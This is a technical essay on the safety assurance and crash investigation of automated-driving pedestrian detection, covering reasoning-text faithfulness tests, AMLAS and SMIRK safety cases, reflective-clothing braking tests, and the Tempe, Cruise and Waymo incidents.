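AutoVLA, like ORION, depends more on whether text is present than on what it means. Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning, and does so more consistently than Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to extra reinforcement learning, though they also describe version 1.5 as having a stronger language model and more training data.

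Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text has almost no effect on its path, but giving it a false reason changes the path. In ordinary driving, the decoder can therefore probably reach the same decision from the images alone.

Nguyen and colleagues call the text of Alpamayo 1.5 strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning and driving as weakly coupled. Their results are closer than those words suggest, since both teams found that changing the text's meaning changes Alpamayo 1.5's path. The text's effect can look large on an empty simulated road, where little else influences the path, and small when compared with the effect of blanking every camera. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, but they tested this in only one scene.

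Chembu and colleagues mainly tested whether models can identify what matters in a scene. For example, a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk doesn't affect the car yet but would after one step into the road. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 31% of questions about such cases correctly, compared with 70% for the general model that shares its language backbone. Unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across 13 models, accuracy on the benchmark's questions barely correlated with path error, so a manufacturer can't use good answers as evidence of good driving.

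Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path went to the side named in the text. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 from another, about what chance would give. This probably understates how often Alpamayo's path agreed with its text, because the test uses where the path ends, and a car that nudges left around a parked van on a road that bends right will end up on the right.

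### How an assessor can run the test

An assessor can combine these methods. The manufacturer has to provide a way to insert text before the decoder runs, and the test should include pedestrians at dusk, in rain and partly hidden. For each scene, the assessor would:

1. Reinsert the model's own reason with the same random seed. The path should stay the same, or the insertion itself is affecting the result.
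2. Insert a paraphrase, to measure the effect of wording alone.
3. Reverse the meaning, for example by replacing "slow down for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear".
4. Delete the text, and separately shuffle its words.
5. Restore normal operation, erase the pedestrian from the images, and let the model write a new reason and path.

Suppose the car in the dusk example plans to cover 11.0 metres in the next two seconds. With a paraphrase it plans 11.2 metres, with "the road is clear" 14.2, and with blank cameras 16.0. The effect of the meaning is

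(14.2 − 11.0) − (11.2 − 11.0) = 3.0 metres

which is 60% of the 5.0 metres caused by blanking the cameras. The text would then be a real part of the explanation. It would also be a hazard, because a false "road is clear" takes the car 3 metres closer to the pedestrian.

If the text had no effect on braking, the car would brake for a visible pedestrian regardless of the text. That would be safer, but the manufacturer could no longer offer the text as the reason the car braked. A high score therefore isn't automatically good, and the manufacturer should state before the test whether the text is meant as an explanation, a warning signal or only a convenience for developers.

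Erasing the pedestrian from the image tests whether the stated reason matches what the model responded to in the image, which editing the text can't test. Manalu and colleagues found that the new text consistently omitted the erased object, which is encouraging, but the path didn't always follow the new text. The assessor should also leave the pedestrian in place and erase the lamp post beside them. If the new text omits the pedestrian, the original sentence was true of the street but hid a mistake in perception.

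If the model's text is used as a warning signal, the manufacturer should report how many dangerous deviations the alarm catches and how often it raises a false alarm, separately for each triggering condition. These figures should be obtained without using a clean copy of the image. The assessor doesn't need proof that the text controls the path for this use. The manufacturer should also count the labelled pedestrians that the text doesn't mention in any frame, because an alarm triggered by changes in the text can't catch them.

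## Arguing that a detector is safe without being able to read it

A manufacturer can argue that its car is safe even if nobody can interpret how its pedestrian detector works. Its engineers work out what the detector has to do for the car to avoid hitting people, turn that into measurable limits, and test whether the detector stays within them. This produces the kind of safety case that the new UN rules on automated driving require. These tests can expose dangerous failures, but only in conditions that somebody thought to test.

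### From a pedestrian crossing to measurable limits

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the car's safety requirements depend on the detector.
2. Turn those into requirements for the detector that a test can check.
3. Specify and collect the images for training and testing.
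4. Train the detector and test it internally.
5. Have independent testers try it on images the developers have never seen.
6. Install it in the car, test the whole system and monitor it in use.

The second stage must always cover performance and robustness (how well the detector works despite changes such as poor light or a worn sensor). Interpretability is optional, but a team that includes it must show how it affects safety.

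Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through the early stages for a self-driving car approaching a crossing in daylight in the UK. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone crossing. They assume that the car travels at 60 km/h, slows by 20 km/h every second when it brakes comfortably, and needs about 50 metres to stop. The detector must therefore find everyone on the crossing, or within a metre of it, from 50 metres away. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and must place each one within 50 centimetres of their true position.

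Because this reasoning is written down, anyone can check it. A car that loses 20 km/h every second stops from 60 km/h in three seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 metres. Fifty metres is the distance it would travel in three seconds without braking. The apparent mistake does no harm here because it makes the requirement stricter. An assessor could find it without knowing anything about neural networks.

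Fourteen more requirements concern the images, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, the images must show the kinds of crossing found in the UK, and the boxes that people draw around pedestrians must not be more than 10% too large. Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, one of the datasets in Florez-Zela's audit, against this list. JAAD had no pelican crossings, fog or running pedestrians, and most of the people in it were much less than 50 metres away.

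They also trained a detector on JAAD. Its log-average miss rate was 29% for people over 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, a group that would include the invented pedestrian at dusk. It's hard to say how far these results fall short, because the requirements set no maximum for this measure. Several requirements also specify only a "sufficient range" of weather or pedestrians.

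### A complete safety case for a simulated car

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapts these requirements and makes them more specific for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. For instance, it requires pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. It also limits the system to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case therefore does not cover the dusk pedestrian, who falls outside these limits.

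The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe. They rated ghost braking as harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed but can't counteract sudden emergency braking.

They generated images from 4,928 simulated scenarios, using eight human figures that moved at different speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The developers trained the detector on three of the figures and tested it internally on two more. Engineers from a different company then tested it on the last three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

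The results below are from this independent test. The last column adds a check for unfamiliar images, which can cancel a detection.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
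| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety case gives two conflicting values for the last limit. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the table of results allows 3%. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

The 93% limit also has a weak basis, because it comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed in simulation that it was good enough for SMIRK, but didn't calculate it from an acceptable number of collisions. A safety case can trace each number to a hazard on paper without showing that the number is right.

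### The check that rejected a construction worker

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns from familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK crops the image around each detection, runs the crop through the autoencoder and calculates

error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

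If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as something other than a pedestrian and keeps doing so, whatever later images show. The check covers only objects at least 10 metres away, because it proved unreliable at closer range.

It worked well against ghost braking. It rejected every simple shape and cut false alarms by a factor of 14, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

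In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses involved the construction worker, the only man in the test, while 203 involved the child and 13 the woman. If the three pedestrians appeared about equally often, as the scripted scenarios suggest, SMIRK missed the construction worker in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, but the average across all three pedestrians is 3.2%.

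The independent testers nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, including one to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The safety case's log of known errors lists children and partly hidden people, but not the construction worker. The developers had trained the autoencoder on three figures in casual or business clothes, so it probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar.

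Tests of the whole system didn't reveal the problem. The team listed 2,430 combinations of appearance, position, speed and direction, and chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. SMIRK began braking immediately in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. This still counted as a pass because the criterion only required SMIRK to start braking. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios and in four slightly altered repeats, and SMIRK braked in all eight.

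### How many clean runs are enough

Eight runs without a failure are much weaker evidence than they sound. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, a tester finds the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For eight runs, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31. The tester can rule out a failure rate above 31% but not a rate of 20%.

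| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 8 | Above 31% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Above 0.01% |

For rare failures, the number of failure-free runs needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. A single failure raises the required number of runs from 2,995 to about 4,740. Showing that automated cars meet the EU's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or more than three years with 1,000 cars driving continuously.

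The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, does three runs at each speed in each scenario, according to its *Front crash prevention*. This is a reasonable way to compare how much cars slow down, which is what the rating measures, but it can't show that a car rarely fails.

The formula also holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of the situations the car will meet. Three thousand runs without a miss, all with a dummy in dark clothes, would not show whether the detector works for reflective clothes. Choosing pedestrians at random from real traffic helps only partly. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 wears reflective workwear, and the detector misses all of them but no one else. A random sample of 100 pedestrians has a 61% chance of including no one in such workwear, and even a perfect measurement of the overall miss rate would give only 0.5%.

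### Reflective clothing on the test track

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the dummy's clothing (black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints) and the street lighting (none, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends).

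The IIHS publicised the results in January 2025. The table combines the study's figures with the details in Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025).

| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Black clothes, no street lighting, low beams | Did not slow | Slowed by 30% | Stopped |
| Black clothes, no street lighting, high beams | Slowed by 40% | Slowed by 68% | Stopped |
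| Reflective jacket | Did not slow in any lighting | Slowed more than for black with 0 or 10 lux, less with 20 | Stopped |
| Reflective strips | Did not slow | Did not slow | Stopped in all but one run |
| White clothes | Did not slow without lighting, did best with 10 lux | Slowed less as lighting increased | Stopped |

The Forester's 2% comes from one collision in about 50 runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. Even so, the difference from the other two cars is far too large to be chance, and it shows that a production car could avoid hitting pedestrians in these clothes.

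Carrier Management (2025) reported in January that an earlier IIHS test had given the CR-V an "advanced" rating at night, the second-best result. The dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers. A buyer who relied on the rating would have had no reason to expect that the car might not brake at all for a road worker.

Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark. In night-time tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided the pedestrian in 60% of runs in 2025, up from 0% in 2019 (Carrier Management, October 2025). High-visibility clothing still caused problems.

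The German motoring club ADAC tested the emergency braking assistants of six current models from manufacturers including BYD and Tesla, as ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reported on 27 October. For each car, ADAC first found a speed at which it could avoid a dummy without high-visibility clothing, then repeated the test at that speed with the dummy in other clothes. Fakti.bg's *ADAC* reports that all six cars avoided an adult dummy in a simple warning vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all for one in standard reflective workwear.

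The results for a child were similar. All six cars recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes CLA coped when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. ADAC still recommends reflective clothing because it judges that the benefit of visibility to human drivers outweighs the risk that the braking system reacts late.

### People the test images leave out

A detector can also miss some groups of people more often than others, and an overall miss rate doesn't show this. Gauerhof and colleagues found that the JAAD dataset lacked people with disabilities and a range of skin colours. Even a good score on JAAD therefore can't show whether a detector misses darker-skinned pedestrians more often.

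SMIRK's team reported results separately for men, women and children. With the check switched on, SMIRK found 99.4% of children within 80 metres but only 76% of those further away, who covered very few pixels. The simulator's figures could be compared only by gender and age, so the safety case doesn't cover skin colour. Each category also had only one figure in the independent test, so the result for "men" came from one man in work clothes. Adding a second man in a suit would have halved the apparent problem without improving detection of the first.

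How much a test without misses shows about a group depends on how many people from that group it included. If a test set of 10,000 people includes 100 wheelchair users and the detector finds all of them, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be 3%. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1% for this group, a manufacturer needs to test the detector on about 3,000 wheelchair users, in varied light and at varied distances, without a miss.

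### What a failed test doesn't explain

Kidd and Spivey showed that two cars failed but didn't establish why. They suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms "too brittle" for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. ADAC didn't establish a cause either. According to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, it suspects that the sensors register the person but the software fails to classify them as a pedestrian, and that reflectors placed low on the child's body made classification harder.

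The cause matters because it determines what else will fail. If light reflected by the strips overwhelms the camera, a reflective pram might cause the same failure, and dimmer headlights would help. If the strips break up the outline of the body, plain white strips in the same pattern might cause the failure in daylight too. If the detector has learned to associate reflective stripes with barriers and road signs, the greatest danger would be at roadworks, and more training images of workers should help.

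Further tests can separate these possibilities. Engineers could replace the reflective strips with matte ones, move them from the legs to the chest, or put them on a barrier. These tests don't require an interpretable detector, but someone has to suggest a cause before engineers can design a test for it.

The manufacturer also needs to find out which part of the software failed, because an outside tester sees only whether the car brakes. SMIRK's detector found the construction worker in nearly every image, but the separate check then discarded the detection. On a test track, this would look the same as a detector failing to recognise work clothes. A heat map of the detection would probably have shown nothing wrong, while a log of each module's output would have shown immediately that the check was at fault.

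### Second sensors and simple rules

AMLAS lets a team set looser requirements for the detector if a component that doesn't use machine learning can do part of its job. How much this helps depends on how the car combines their outputs. Suppose a camera misses 4% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of pedestrians. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 8.8%, which is worse than either sensor alone.

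SMIRK works the second way. The radar must report an object on a collision course before the software looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. This reduces ghost braking, but it means the radar can't compensate when the camera misses a pedestrian.

Sensors may also fail together. If some condition defeats both sensors in 1% of encounters, a car that brakes on either signal misses at least 1% of pedestrians instead of 0.2%. ADAC's six cars included some with only cameras and some with cameras and radar, and Auto.cz reports the weakness in both kinds. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes older night-time tests of eight small SUVs, in which no type of technology did better than the rest. A manufacturer that relies on a second sensor should therefore measure how often both miss the same person.

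Repeated images have the same limitation. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right in 80% of frames and a system that uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk looks much the same in all five frames, so a detector that misses them in one will probably miss them in the others.

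Simple rules can make up for some errors. AMLAS suggests that, because people don't vanish, the car can keep track of a pedestrian for a few frames after the detector loses them. Rules can also override a bad plan, as they did when CW-Net's planner would have hit a cyclist, but in that case the perception system had detected the cyclist. Rules can't respond to a pedestrian that no system has detected.

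A rule to brake for any solid object in the car's path wouldn't depend on recognising a person. If ADAC is right about what caused the failures it found, such a rule could prevent many of them. It would also make the car brake for more harmless objects, so the designers would have to show that this unnecessary braking doesn't cause more crashes than the rule prevents.

The car should also monitor whether it is still in the conditions its safety case covers. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. That would suit the dusk example, because daylight fades slowly enough for the driver to take over before anyone steps off the kerb. SMIRK's team found that an autoencoder could detect nightfall when it examined whole images. They switched to crops because the autoencoder could not reject cones and cubes using whole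 images, but a separate light sensor could detect nightfall instead.

### Whether good performance is enough

Some people would judge a driving system only by its results, a position that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took in 2018. Performance is what matters to the person crossing the road, and explanations can be plausible but false. The reflective-clothing tests exposed a serious fault without anyone looking inside the software.

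The experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) disagreed about how much explanations add. One thought certification might have to move towards assessing whether a system is likely to reduce traffic deaths and injuries. Another pointed out that people often decide by intuition and justify their decisions afterwards, so requiring the true reasons for an AI system's decisions sets a stricter standard than any human driver could meet.

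But a system can reduce injuries overall without helping everyone. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve a system that did nothing for road workers after dark. The regulator could require separate results for each group and condition, but would need to know which ones to include, and no one knew to include reflective strips until someone tested them.

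The main argument against relying on performance is that nobody knows how far a test result generalizes. One of the experts explained that conventional software testing assumes that a result for one input holds for similar inputs, and that competent programmers don't make completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network. The CX-5 slowed more for a reflective jacket than for black clothes under 10 lux of street lighting, but less under 20 lux, so an engineer who had tested only at 10 lux would have drawn the wrong conclusion about 20 lux.

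Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explainable AI and certification, all from German-speaking countries and recruited through the researchers' own contacts. Most had seen explanations expose errors during development but expected them to provide little assurance that a finished system is safe. Some thought explanations would hardly matter for certification. Others wanted to include them as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove specific properties of a network. Almost all doubted that anyone could measure explainability, at least without user studies.

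Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, so either the manufacturer has to guarantee that it is correct or the certifier has to learn how to check it. This problem affects existing standards. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends analysing a model's interpretability to show that its decisions depend on relevant data.

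The performance side seems right that test results should decide whether a car is approved. Explanations can still suggest what to test. For example, a heat map that drew attention to the strips on a worker's legs could have led to a track test before the car went on sale.

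## Finding the cause after a pedestrian is hit

Like the people who tested reflective clothing, a crash investigator can see that a car failed without learning why, but the investigator has only one run to study. The car's records partly help. They can show what the software output at each moment and which written rules it then applied, but rarely why a neural network produced that output.

### Tempe, 2018

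On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
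|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
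| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The changing labels did so much harm because of rules that Uber's engineers had written. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving sideways.

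The engineers had also not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one.

Another set of rules delayed the braking. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. According to the log, the software at that moment classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms. It then planned only a gentle slowdown, because its designers had ruled out hard braking when a collision was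 unavoidable.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these rules raised the impact speed. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Without the one-second delay, it would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and, within its usual limits, hit her at about 56 km/h. If the braking had also built up at the faster rate Uber adopted later, 20 m/s² each second, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

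The car also had a human operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash while a phone streamed a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### What the Tempe record left unexplained

The investigation didn't establish why the network never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. One passage in the NTSB report attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. But in the design the report describes, the missing rule for such crossings affects the predicted path, which the software calculates after assigning a label. Another passage states that the software could identify pedestrians but didn't account for them crossing there. The report otherwise states only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

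The bicycle at her side is an obvious possible cause. Darkness is less likely, because lidar supplies its own light. An engineer could have tested the bicycle's influence by deleting it from the recorded lidar data and rerunning the same software, but the published reports describe no such test.

Uber ran the recorded sensor data through newer software from September 2018. It reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere, but it also included other changes, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The test therefore shows that the newer software would have avoided this crash, but not which of the changes was responsible.

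Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation didn't test whether the real ones would have recognised her. Thatcham Research provided better evidence with a track test, in which a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

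Even without an explanation for the labels, the NTSB could identify design decisions that made the crash more likely. A car that kept an object's history would handle changing labels better, whatever caused them. But the NTSB couldn't predict which other pedestrians the network would mislabel.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped for an instant, then drove forward about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

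The perception system detected the woman 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and it labelled and tracked her correctly until the Nissan struck her. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. However, the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

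The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculates that this was the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. By then the software was labelling and tracking her only intermittently, and it didn't start to brake until 0.25 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent didn't estimate the effect of the delay, but at the 6 m/s² deceleration that the EU rules assume for most vehicles, another half second of braking would have cut the speed by about 11 km/h.

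The dragging had a different cause. The software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. Only the woman's raised leg was visible to the relevant lidar sensors, the tracked position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact. It was programmed to respond to this by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car kept driving.

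These written rules let Exponent rule out an unsteady label as a cause. After a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so a steady "pedestrian" label would have led to the same response. In Tempe, a steady label might have changed the predicted path.

Exponent calls the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the dragging. One could also call that error a symptom of the wrong tracked position, or of a design that let the car move before it had located the person it hit. The choice of root cause affects the remedy. Better tracking would help in similar collisions, while a rule to stay still whenever the person's position is uncertain would also cover unforeseen tracking errors. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could pull over after hitting someone low on the ground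 when it should have stayed still.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report blacks out many details of the sensors and software. Koopman (2024), a separate safety analysis of the crash, draws mainly on the same investigation.

### Two Waymo cases from 2026

As of April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) listed only two completed cases, Tempe and a 2017 shuttle crash in Las Vegas. Both open cases involve Waymo, and their preliminary findings are public.

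On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near her school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 27 km/h and braked before hitting her, but doesn't yet attribute the crash to any part of the software.

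*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 10 km/h. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. If this account is right, perception worked, and the main question is whether the planner should have chosen a lower speed near a school. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle that, because it puts the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same initial speed.

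The other case, in Austin, Texas, involved no collision. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The human error is clear from the recorded exchange, but the exchange doesn't explain why the software needed help when the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.

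### Replaying a crash

A replay runs the car's software again on the recorded sensor data. It lets an investigator test possible causes:

1. Preserve the sensor data exactly as the network received it, every intermediate output, and the software, weights, map and settings in use at the time.
2. Run the recording without changes and check that the outputs match the log. If they don't, later replays may not be testing what happened in the crash.
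3. Replace one module's output with the correct one. If the planner brakes when it receives the right box, its original failure to brake was a symptom of an earlier error.
4. Change one feature of the scene or one rule at a time, then try combinations.
5. Repeat any change that prevents the crash on other recordings, to see whether it helps generally or causes new problems.

Suppose the car in the invented dusk example hit the pedestrian. The log shows that the software discarded the detection, and four replays give these results:

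| Change | Confidence | Threshold | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.75 | Discarded |
| Erase the lamp post | 0.58 | 0.75 | Discarded |
| Lighten the coat | 0.81 | 0.75 | Kept |
| Lower the threshold | 0.60 | 0.50 | Kept |

The lamp post had little effect. Either a lighter coat or a lower threshold would have prevented the miss, so the dark coat and the high threshold both caused it. The manufacturer can't control what people wear, but it can train the detector on more dark clothing or lower the threshold. Replaying other recordings with the lower threshold would show how many false alarms it adds.

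Changing one thing at a time can make a rule that matters look irrelevant. In the Tempe crash, adding a road-crossing goal for pedestrians would have changed nothing by itself, because the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Uber could have separated the effects of a correct label, a retained history and a crossing goal by replaying the crash with all eight combinations of the three.

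If the car brakes during a replay of recorded data when the real car did not, its sensors would view the street from a position that the recording does not cover. The investigator then needs a simulator, whose images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector.

### Explanations made after the crash

A heat map made after a crash is a hypothesis about the cause. If a heat map of the Tempe crash highlighted the bicycle, an engineer could delete the bicycle from the recording and replay it through the detector, then repeat the test with a similar amount of data deleted elsewhere as a control. If only the first deletion produced a steady "pedestrian" label, the heat map would have identified a real cause. If the labels kept changing without the bicycle, the map would be wrong or incomplete, even if it looked plausible.

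If an investigator asks a driving model after the crash why it didn't brake, the model's answer is new text, not a record of what happened. A reason that the car logged before the crash is a record of what the model wrote, but the investigator still has to replay the scene with a different reason in its place to see whether the reason affected the car's path.

Priyadershi and colleagues derive four criteria for explanations used in investigations. An explanation should locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and help update the safety case. They rule out heat maps, SHAP rankings and written reasons as ways to separate causes from symptoms, but a replay can do this because it involves changing something and measuring the effect.

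The experiments also suggest that investigators need the inputs as well as the outputs. A model trained to diagnose problems from downstream signals alone was right about 30% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 30.8%.

### What the car has to record

The UN rules on automated driving require cars to record safety-relevant data. A proposal of 15 May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would set the recording interval for images at 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The proposal came a month before the vote, so this figure needs to be checked against Annex 6 of the adopted text.

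If the interval is centred on the first impact, it would cover everything the Tempe car recorded about the woman, from 5.6 seconds before the crash onward. It would be slightly too short for the San Francisco crash, where the woman stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her and the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after.

Investigators couldn't replay either case from images alone, because both cars also used lidar. In Tempe, the woman became visible on video only about 2 seconds before impact, but radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before that. An investigator with only the video might wrongly conclude that the software had no time to react. Compressed or reduced images might also produce different detections from the originals.

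A buyer can ask for more than the rules require. The car should keep the data from every sensor the network uses, detections below the confidence threshold, each object's tracked positions and predicted paths, and the planner's decisions. Before approving the car, an assessor could pick a few ordinary drives and ask the manufacturer to replay them. If the replayed outputs don't match the logs, the records probably won't support an investigation after a crash.

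### When there are no object labels

If an end-to-end model without object labels had been driving in Tempe, the record might have contained only the sensor data and a planned path straight ahead. That path would look the same whether the model had failed to detect the woman or had detected her but treated her as staying in the next lane. The labels and predicted paths in Uber's actual log helped investigators tell these errors apart.

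Replay can recover part of this information. The investigator could erase the woman from the recording and see whether the car's path changes. If it doesn't, she had no effect on the car's driving. The investigator could then place her standing still in the car's lane. If the model now brakes, it can respond to a person with a bicycle, and her movement or position may better explain the original failure.

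If an end-to-end model produces pedestrian boxes, the manufacturer could log them. A logged box would show that some part of the network detected the pedestrian, but the planned path may not depend on that part. The investigator would still need replays to find out whether the detection affected the path.
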